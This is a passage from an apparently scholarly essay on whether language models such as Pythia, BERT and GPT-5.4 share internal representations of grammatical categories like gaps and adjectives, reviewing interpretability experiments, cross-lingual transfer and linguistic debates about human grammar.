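Activation patching doesn't always find sharing, which makes the result for gaps more convincing. Kumon and Yanaka also studied words like *any* and *ever*, which need a suitable context such as a negation, a question or a conditional. Some linguists have tried to explain all these contexts with one condition on meaning, but the components that patching identified as important differed from one context to another.

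Rozner and Shain tested for sharing without using learned directions. They trained Pythia-1.4B for a few steps on a single altered example, such as *I know who the man liked* followed by *him* instead of a period, and checked which other predictions changed. If the model represents gaps in a general way, the change should spread to other gap constructions. It did, and it affected them much more than matching sentences without a gap, even though the test used different continuations from the training example. The change also spread between one-clause and two-clause sentences, so the weak transfer across clauses in the earlier study may partly reflect that study's method. Models with random weights showed no such spread.

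Similar evidence comes from BERT, an older kind of model. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered the information in BERT's activations about where relative clauses begin and end. The effects on agreement generalized considerably across types of relative clause.

### Fifteen languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues extended the method to fifteen languages and four multilingual models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They studied gaps in embedded questions, number agreement between subject and verb, and gender agreement between a name and a later pronoun. For each phenomenon, they learned a direction in one language and applied it in the others. Seven languages, including English, Russian and Bulgarian,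 appeared in all three tests. Others were missing from some tests. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number, so it could not be tested for number agreement.

The directions worked significantly better across languages than on the controls, which included the other two phenomena and ungrammatical continuations. Brinkmann and colleagues had already found features that several languages share, but they used sparse dictionaries. The newer team avoided these partly because of their instability and their results on untrained models. Rozner and Shain criticize distributed alignment search for much the same problem with untrained models. The controls in the fifteen-language study help address this criticism, but running the study on an untrained model would address it more directly.

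Greater syntactic distance between languages predicted weaker transfer at all nine sentence positions in the main analysis. The team measured this distance using databases of grammatical properties such as word order. Model size had no clear overall effect.

In mGPT, the only model whose training data could be examined, some languages were hubs that both gave and received a lot of transfer. The hubs tended to resemble many of the other languages, and were not necessarily those with the most training text. The hub results are based on only 7 to 13 languages per phenomenon.

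Grammatical similarity may not be what causes directions to transfer between languages, since languages with similar grammar also tend to share vocabulary and word pieces. These measures rose and fell together in the study, and the team didn't have enough data to separate them. But shared spelling can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

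If languages shared a single universal category, we would most naturally expect equal transfer between all of them, once differences in vocabulary and word order no longer interfere. The observed pattern fits Haspelmath's view more easily, because that view allows each language to have its own categories, which can still resemble one another. However, none of the three tests concerns a part of speech. Number agreement involves subjects, but the swap changes whether the subject is singular or plural, not whether the model treats a noun as a subject.

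### A model trained on child-scale data

Pythia was trained on far more text than any person encounters, so Desai and Nair studied a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They compared main-clause questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
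|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Both directions transferred, but they worked less well than in the settings they came from. Matching animacy again helped. The effects grew slowly, from about 0.8 after one million words to about 3 after ten million and more than 8 after about fifty million. Children are sensitive to gaps by around 18 months, so Desai and Nair conclude that children need some built-in bias that the model lacks.

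They had expected questions, the more common construction, to be the better source, as the effect of frequency in Pythia seemed to suggest, but topicalization transferred better to questions than questions did to topicalization. They suggest that the model had developed a representation specific to questions because it saw so many of them. The asymmetry disappeared with still more training, which might mean that the model began with construction-specific patterns and generalized later. Kumon and Yanaka saw a related effect of frequency in Pythia. Embedded questions nearly reached their final scores by training step 4,000, while pseudoclefts were still short of theirs at step 10,000, though both constructions ended up using the same mechanism.

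### One category or a family of constructions

These results count against the idea that the model learned each construction entirely separately. If questions and clefts had nothing in common inside the model, a direction from one should have had no special effect on the other. The results also seem to count against a single uniform category, since transfer depends on the construction, the animacy of the filler and the language.

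The second inference is weaker, because uneven transfer can arise even when the model uses a single general signal. Suppose the activation difference between source and base is $g + q$ in questions and $g + c$ in clefts. Here $g$ is a gap signal that alone affects the prediction, while $q$ and $c$ merely mark the construction. All three have length 1 and are perpendicular. The search wants to push the activation as far as possible along $g$, and for questions the best direction turns out to lie 22.5 degrees from $g$, tilted toward $q$. The resulting push along $g$ is

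$$\text{questions: } (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)\cos\theta \approx 1.21 \qquad \text{clefts: } \cos^2\theta \approx 0.85$$

with $\theta = 22.5^\circ$. Transfer is therefore only 71 percent as strong, although the model treats gaps identically in both constructions. The losses in the child-scale model are of roughly this size: the question direction kept 59 percent of its score on topicalization, and the topicalization direction kept 80 percent of its score on questions.

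Particular words can also limit transfer even when the mechanism stays the same. Speakers accept *I know what she looked down and saw* more readily than *I know what she hates art and loves*. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, learned directions from ordinary embedded questions and applied them to 33 such pairs of verb phrases in three models. The directions worked better on pairs where the model assigned a gap a higher probability. They conclude that the models use the usual gap mechanism for all the pairs, but that some combinations of words partly block it. This conclusion would appeal both to usage-based linguists, who emphasize particular words, and to defenders of general categories, who emphasize shared mechanisms.

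Constructionists can also accept sharing. In most versions of construction grammar, specific constructions inherit properties from more general ones, so questions and clefts could both inherit their gap from an abstract pattern. Computer models of construction learning also form general constructions from specific ones. For example, *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024) describes a system by Chang that merges two constructions with shared structure. On this account, similar constructions should share more, which is roughly what happened with pseudoclefts and topicalization.

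Inheritance makes the constructionist view more plausible but harder to test. If the abstract pattern covers every gap, it functions much like a general category, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether the model also keeps separate knowledge of each construction. One possible rule for where abstraction should occur, from *CALaMo* (2023), is that learners form an abstract construction mainly when its instances are moderately similar. If the specific and abstract patterns are used in nearly the same way, the specific one is enough, and if they are used very differently, they may be unrelated. Researchers could measure these similarities in a corpus and use them to predict the strength of transfer before running any swaps.

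### The missing experiment for adjectives and subjects

All these sentences come from narrow templates. Gaps also differ from word classes in that a gap has much the same consequence everywhere, whereas the consequence of an adjective depends on the construction. After *a clean*, a model should predict a noun, but after *they seem clean*, it should predict the end of the sentence. A general adjective direction would have to combine with its context to produce the right prediction in each case.

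No one appears to have published a swap experiment that tests whether a direction for ADJ or subject transfers between constructions. For ADJ, researchers could use words like *clean*, *dry* and *open*, which can be adjectives or verbs. They would learn a direction on *clean* from the source *they seem clean*, where a period is likely next, and the base *they must clean*, where *the* is likely next. They would then test the same direction on other words, using pairs such as the source *they want a dry* and the base *they want to dry*. If the direction represents adjectives in general, the swap should make the model predict a noun such as *towel* after *they want to dry*. If it represents only adjectives after verbs like *seem*, the swap would have little effect or make a period more likely.

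The two constructions have different preceding words and different continuations, so neither the preceding words nor the continuations could explain successful transfer. The test would still need to be repeated on an untrained model and to include, as a control, words like *walk*, which can be nouns or verbs. Using new words in the test matters because Houghton and colleagues found that much of the change between a word's noun and verb uses is specific to that word.

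An experiment on subjects would be harder to design, since it would have to change which noun the model treats as the subject without changing either noun's number. Researchers might learn a direction from active sentences that makes a later verb agree with a different noun, then test whether it has the same effect in passives. *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) suggests that this transfer could be weak. Its classifiers separated subjects from objects in multilingual BERT, even across languages, but gave ambiguous results for the subjects of passives. The study only classified activations, so it doesn't show how the model uses them.

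Rozner and Shain trained RoBERTa-large to replace a comparative such as *taller* with *tall* in one sentence. The change spread to other comparatives but hardly at all to nouns like *teacher*, which also end in *-er*. The model therefore has a category that goes beyond spelling, but the experiment covers only one of Croft's four adjective constructions. A next step would be to test whether the change also spreads to *very tall* or *the tall woman*.

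Tests with invented words examine transfer through behavior alone. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes one in which BERT learned *blick* from phrases like *the blick* and *dax* from phrases like *they dax*. BERT then showed some ability to prefer *I went to a blick* to *I went to a dax*. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) found that training had moved the new words' vectors toward those of known words in the same class. Vectors sampled from the same regions also gave above-chance results without any training. BERT could therefore have succeeded because *blick* had come to resemble familiar nouns, even if the model had no separate noun category.

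*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) provides the closest test of sparse features themselves and includes models trained on a simple form of English. Features from ordinary autoencoders correlated with parts of speech, but changing them had no corresponding effect on the output. Only autoencoders trained with an extra term that rewarded causal effects produced features with clear effects. Adjective features were expected to make nouns more likely, which fits *the old wall* but not *the wall is old*.

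If researchers found an adjective direction that worked in both constructions, they could use it to check an autoencoder for the same model. They would compare the direction with the decoder directions of the autoencoder's adjective features, singly and in groups, and test whether changing those features had the same effects. If no combination did, the autoencoder's dictionary would be missing something that the model uses.

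## From features in a model to claims about human grammar

If researchers found an adjective direction that worked both before nouns and after *seem*, they would have learned something about only one model, whereas Baker and Croft disagree about human languages and the people who speak them. Drawing a conclusion about their dispute from a sparse feature takes four inferences, and each needs a premise that can't be drawn from the feature itself.

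| Inference | Extra premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the feature to the model's computation | The feature's direction affects predictions as the category should | The feature is a by-product of sparse training |
| From the computation to the text | The model learned the category from a regularity in its training text | The feature responds to the first token, whatever it is |
| From the text to speakers' grammar | Speakers draw the same generalization from that regularity | Speakers repeat stored phrases that happen to fit the pattern |
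| From speakers' grammar to the linguist's category | The linguist intends the category as a description of speakers' minds | The category is a convention for annotators |

If each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones above it, the probability that all four are true would be $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The 80 percent figure is invented, and some premises are easier to check than others. Interventions can test whether a direction affects predictions, and a corpus search can find the regularity in the text, but no experiment on a model can establish what speakers do with that regularity.

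Text also reflects much more than grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from the older model GPT-2, which assigns the ungrammatical *Snails died the old* a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* about $2^{-55}$. The ungrammatical string is roughly 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Length, memory limits and plausibility also affect both the probability of a sentence and people's judgments of it. A feature that helps predict text may track any of these, so researchers have to hold them constant before they attribute the feature to grammar.

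### Three claims a category can make

A linguist can use "adjective" to summarize how words are distributed in a corpus, to name a unit in speakers' minds, or to compare languages. Whether facts about speakers bear on the category depends on which of these the linguist is doing.

As a summary of where words occur, "adjective" implies that words found in some contexts tend to occur in certain others, so knowing a word's class helps predict where it will appear. Researchers can test this with corpus counts, without a model. A model might lead them to another grouping that predicts more, but that would only make "adjective" a worse summary and wouldn't show that it is false.

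Baker, Aarts and Croft disagree about the unit in speakers' minds. Evidence from a model can't directly show that speakers lack a category, because they may have categories that the model lacks, but it can refute some arguments that they have one. One such argument is that people who extend *zorpy* from *a zorpy coat* to *my coat is zorpier* must have a general adjective class. That argument would fail if a model extended new words just as freely without a general class, though speakers might still have one. It would be hard to show that the model has no such class, since a sparse dictionary can miss it.

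Haspelmath holds that tools for comparison can't be true or false, so a model can't refute them. UD's labels are partly such tools, because its designers wanted to bring out parallels between languages. A model could at most show that other labels are more useful, for example because interventions based on them transfer better between languages.

### Models as evidence about language

Futrell and Mahowald treat language models as "model systems" that show how a learner very different from what linguists had assumed can acquire linguistic structure, and whose results suggest hypotheses about the brain. They reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that the models' success makes linguistic theory unnecessary.

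Critics compare neural networks to epicycles, the circles upon circles with which Ptolemy described the planets' motions. Enough epicycles can approximate any path, so their success revealed nothing about why planets move as they do. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald's (2026) reply to 25 commentaries, partly answers this objection by arguing that the patterns a network learns easily matter more than those it could represent in principle. In an experiment by Kallini and colleagues, for example, models found every artificially altered version of English harder to learn than English itself. This result is informative about learning, but it doesn't show that speakers and models have the same categories.

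Futrell and Mahowald also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of "real patterns". People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so nothing in their heads need correspond to that belief. Ascribing it to them still helps predict what they will do. Grammatical categories might be real in the same way. If so, "adjective" needs no counterpart inside a speaker or a model. A missing adjective feature then doesn't count against the category, but finding one isn't needed to support it either.

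Futrell and Mahowald think the success of language models favors usage-based linguistics, because the models learn from use and nobody built grammatical rules into them. Several commentators, including Bunzeck and colleagues, object that models trained only on text lack the interaction central to human language use. Futrell and Mahowald largely accept this as a description of simple next-word predictors. So even if a model's features looked exactly like construction slots, they would show what a learner can get from text, which is only part of what usage-based linguists mean by use.

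Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that many tests of models are based on a mistaken view of language. They define a rule as a pattern whose variables accept any member of a broad category, whatever the context or frequency. They think speakers instead know a network of hundreds of thousands of constructions, each with its own restrictions. The ending *-er*, for example, fits most one-syllable adjectives that come in degrees, but not past participles (*benter*). A slot can also change how people interpret its filler, as when *three rest stops ago* turns rest stops into a measure of time. They warn that scoring models against UD can be misleading, because UD is based on the assumption that relations are universal and its annotation is inconsistent for rarer constructions and idioms.

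They also describe a case where the choice of standard mattered. Dentella and colleagues compared models' responses with fixed labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" and found a poor match. Hu and colleagues then compared the models' probabilities with the human judgments Dentella's team had collected and found a strong positive correlation. The second comparison changed both the standard and the method of measuring the models' responses, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

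Weissweiler and colleagues allow for rule-like constructions as a limiting case. Their view, like Croft's, can therefore accommodate almost any feature unless researchers state their predictions in advance. Weissweiler and colleagues' contrast also leaves out classes that are general but graded, like Aarts's.

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, objects to judging models by one theory's standards. Murphy and colleagues had faulted models for failing to draw a syntax tree, in the style of Chomsky's minimalist syntax, for *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw one either, yet uses language well. He concludes that it is "so much the worse for minimalist syntax" if a model also uses language well without conforming to that theory.

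His objection to the test is convincing, but his conclusion goes too far. A child who can't draw a syntax tree may still have the structure it describes, and so may a model. Even if a model clearly lacked that structure, this would show only that fluent language use doesn't require it, and people might still have it. Likewise, a model that uses adjectives well without an ADJ feature shows only that a learner can manage without one, at least in the form a sparse autoencoder would find.

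Skeptics think the success of language models gives no reason to revise theories of human grammar. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) reply to Steven Piantadosi's argument that language models refute Chomsky's approach. They point out that children learn from far less language than models do, and that a scientific theory must explain in terms people can understand, not just predict. Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, proposes instead to treat each network as a theory that predicts which sentences speakers will accept. A wrong prediction would then count against that network as a theory, not against the linguist's category. Sparse features might help to bridge the two positions if they turned a network's predictions into an explanation people could follow, but 81 features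 for ADJ do little to achieve that.

Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, likewise argue that formal theory explains human languages and children's learning better than models do. Resnik, in *Are language models models?*, accepts language models as tools but not as models of cognition. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists would still learn a great deal from studying the aliens, just as dolphins studying their own hunting could learn from sharks, which use electric fields instead of echoes. This is a good reason to use models as a source of hypotheses, but it doesn't answer Resnik's doubt that a system trained on text works like a human speaker, because a model and a speaker could produce the same sentences with different internal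 categories.

### Constructions that speakers don't have

A model might also have categories that speakers lack, and tests that start from linguists' categories will never find them. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) took 100 sentences for each of five English clause types, such as passives and double-object clauses, from UD treebanks. They checked by introspection that each set contained a single clause-level construction. They averaged Pythia-1.4B's activations over each sentence and used k-means clustering to divide each set into two groups.

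A classifier separated the two groups with an F1 between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for the five real constructions. But the groups made no grammatical sense. One included a sentence with *he bought a gatehouse*, and the other included *He bought a postcard*. Dunn and Eida conclude that the model hallucinates constructions.

The classifier's scores are weak evidence for that, because k-means produces groups that are easy to separate. It assigns a sentence's activation $x$ to whichever of two centers, $c_1$ or $c_2$, is nearer. The sentence goes into the first group if $\lVert x-c_1\rVert^2 < \lVert x-c_2\rVert^2$, which simplifies to

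$$2(c_2-c_1)\cdot x < \lVert c_2\rVert^2-\lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$. Their classifier, a logistic regression, learns this kind of rule, so it could score highly even if the activations formed a shapeless cloud. The experiment still shows that high accuracy can't establish a construction when the hypothesis comes from the same activations. That warning also applies to a label someone writes after seeing where a sparse feature fires.

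In another experiment, Dunn and Eida gave GPT-4 an invented name, such as the "Reverted Focus construction", and one example. The model had to pick three more instances from six sentences, all of the same clause type. Its groupings were 90 to 95 percent consistent across examples, whatever the name. But with 100 prompts per name and six sentences drawn at random from 100, a given pair of sentences appears together only about 0.3 times on average. Most pairs that appear together do so only once, so they can't be grouped inconsistently. For pairs that appear together twice, random sorting would average 76 percent consistency. The reported consistency is less impressive than it looks, unless Dunn and Eida excluded pairs that appeared together only once.

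They also consider whether some groups could be constructions that linguists have missed, perhaps from another dialect or register. They reject this for the groups they inspected, but again rely on introspection.

### New words that models don't restrict

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, which Claire Bonial and three co-authors first released in June 2026, provides better evidence of a difference between models and speakers. They studied two processes that usage-based linguists think work against each other. In coercion, people reinterpret a word to suit its construction, so that *drink the bottle* means drinking what is in it. In preemption, people infer that a form is unavailable because they keep hearing another form where the first would have made sense. Hearing *the cat that is asleep* but never *the asleep cat* would teach them to avoid the second.

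To test coercion with new words, the team wrote short contexts that presented a *glempkit* as a container and a *tropmir* as a substance. Two annotators found sentences like *he sipped the glempkit* more natural than ones like *he chipped the tropmir* in 94 percent of 60 pairs. Qwen3-32B matched this preference 85 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 75 percent, but the other models scored between 49 and 65 percent (chance is 50). The claim that models coerce new words therefore holds mainly for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4.

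To study preemption, the team used real a-adjectives such as *asleep* and invented ones such as *asneld*. They compared the models' choices with sentences people produced in a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg. The table shows how often the models and the people put the adjective before the noun, as in *the asneld cat*, instead of in a relative clause.

| | Familiar a-adjectives | Other familiar adjectives | New a-adjectives | Other new adjectives |
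|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

People extended the restriction to new words, with a gap of 26 points. GPT-5.4 had a 10-point gap in the wrong direction, and GPT-4o-mini had a 5-point gap in the right direction, which amounts to only two of 40 items. The comparison isn't exact, because producing a sentence and choosing between two are different tasks. But the models showed the restriction for familiar words in the same task, so the task alone can't explain why it disappeared for new ones.

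The models could also identify the new a-adjectives almost perfectly when asked. The team concludes that the models have the category but don't apply its restriction. Futrell and Mahowald caution, however, that a model may answer explicit questions about language with a different mechanism from the one it uses to produce sentences. Either way, a feature could match the linguist's class of a-adjectives perfectly without doing what the class does for speakers. A good match is therefore no safer a basis for claims about people than a poor one.

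According to the team, models extend coercion but not preemption because a mismatch such as *sipped the glempkit* is visible in the text, whereas nothing in the text marks a combination that speakers avoided. In separate work that the team summarizes, Wang and colleagues took a model's training text and removed sentences like *made the rabbit disappear*, with verbs that take no object. If the model had been using preemption, errors like *disappeared the rabbit* should have become more likely. They became less likely, which suggests that the model had treated the correct form as support for the wrong one.

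A restriction based on meaning carried over to new verbs somewhat better. Verbs like *pull* do not readily take the double object (*pulled me a trailer*), while verbs of giving allow it. GPT-5.4 chose the double object 22.5 points more often for familiar verbs of giving than for familiar verbs like *pull*, and 12.5 points more often when the verbs were new. Models may therefore be closer to speakers where a category follows meaning than where speakers have to learn an arbitrary restriction.

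### Discovering categories with sparse features

Sparse features may be good at suggesting new categories even if they are poor evidence for the ones linguists already have. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders do worst on tasks where researchers specify a concept in advance. In 113 tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, such as detecting whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than classifiers trained on the model's activations. One reason is that reconstructing an activation can only lose information.

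The successes Peng and colleagues describe come from tasks where nobody knew the relevant concept beforehand. Researchers have used sparse features to find out what makes people click on headlines. Others used a related method to show that a model writing a couplet had a "rabbit" feature active before it began the line that ended in *rabbit*. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the concept directly in the data and discard the activations, so even an unreliable feature can lead to a correct hypothesis.

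By this argument, comparing features with UD tags is a test of known concepts, where sparse autoencoders are weakest. But the same distortions affect the discovery of unknown concepts. If training splits a general category into fragments, the dictionary will contain features for the fragments and may have none for the whole category. Labeling the data can expose a bad candidate but can't recover a missing category. Testing many features also produces false discoveries. If 5 percent of useless features passed a test by chance, a dictionary of 131,072 useless features would produce about 6,550. The examples also concern topics and plans, so they don't show that the method works for grammar.

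### Whether a feature has an identity of its own

A single feature may also be misleading because its role depends on other features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) discusses this problem for meaning. Holism is the view that expressions get their meanings from their relations to many other expressions. Sparse features seem to challenge this view by offering basic meanings from which a model could build the meanings of words.

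Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make those features parts of its meaning. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten columns and rebuild many words from the same strips. Nobody could learn what the words mean from the strips. The comparison is a little unfair because people can often interpret sparse features, as Grindrod acknowledges. But the features in his examples don't look like basic meanings either. For *growing* in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest of the four main features responds to forms of *grow*, which leaves the others little to add. One of the others responds to words ending in *-ing*.

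He proposes treating features as units, like words, in a network where similar items have stronger links. The more nearest neighbors an item shares across two networks, the more similarly the networks represent it. For grammar, this would mean comparing both an adjective feature's direction and its neighbors across dictionaries. Researchers could do this with the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained from different seeds, where many features in one had no close counterpart in another.

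Absorption is a reason to look at the whole dictionary, because we can't tell from a narrow feature's firings alone whether it is a specialized category or a general one with gaps. Under holism, a feature's interpretation depends on the other features, but its firings and its F1 against ADJ do not. Grindrod limits his claim to the picture of meaning that models suggest, and doesn't assume that this picture is true of people.

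### Checking a new category

Suppose a feature fires on words for materials before a noun, such as *stone* in *a big stone wall* and *wooden* in *a big wooden door*. UD tags *stone* as a noun and *wooden* as an adjective, but both come after *big*. Linguists already know about this order, so the category is only an illustration. Researchers could test a new category in the same way, by checking whether its words occur in the same position.

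They would first define the category in words, without mentioning activations. Annotators who haven't seen the feature would then label new text. The next question is whether the labels predict anything that UD's tags don't, such as which of two modifiers stands next to the noun. For $n$ phrases with observed orders $o_i$, the average gain in bits is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{tags and new category})}{P(o_i \mid \text{tags})}$$

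Both probabilities should be estimated from other text. For two adjectives like *big* and *wooden*, the tags alone might give each order a probability of 50 percent. If the new category raised the probability of one order to 90 percent, and that order occurred 90 percent of the time, the gain would be about 0.53 bits per phrase. Researchers should also run the procedure on descriptions of randomly chosen features. If those produced similar gains, the result would be no better than chance.

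Testing speakers requires new words, as in Boyd and Goldberg's experiment. Participants could learn that *florp* is a material and then describe a large wall made of it. If they said *a big florp wall*, they might be ordering the words by meaning, without any grammatical category. To tell which, experimenters could teach them an unusual order, *a florp big wall*, and test whether they extend it to other words. If they extended it to all material words but no others, that would support a single category. If they extended it gradually less as the words became less similar in meaning to *florp*, similarity between words would be enough to explain the result.

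The choice of sentences and participants also matters. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend natural examples that people have rated for plausibility, in varied contexts, and warn against training participants to answer as if in a logic class. Dunn and Eida add that researchers must say whose grammar they are testing, since a category may be well established in one dialect or register and absent from another.

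If the category predicted word order in the corpus but speakers didn't extend it to new words, it would be a useful summary of the text, but there would be little evidence that it exists in people's minds. If speakers did extend it, the evidence about them would come from their own behavior, and would still hold if the feature that suggested the category disappeared when researchers retrained the autoencoder with another seed.
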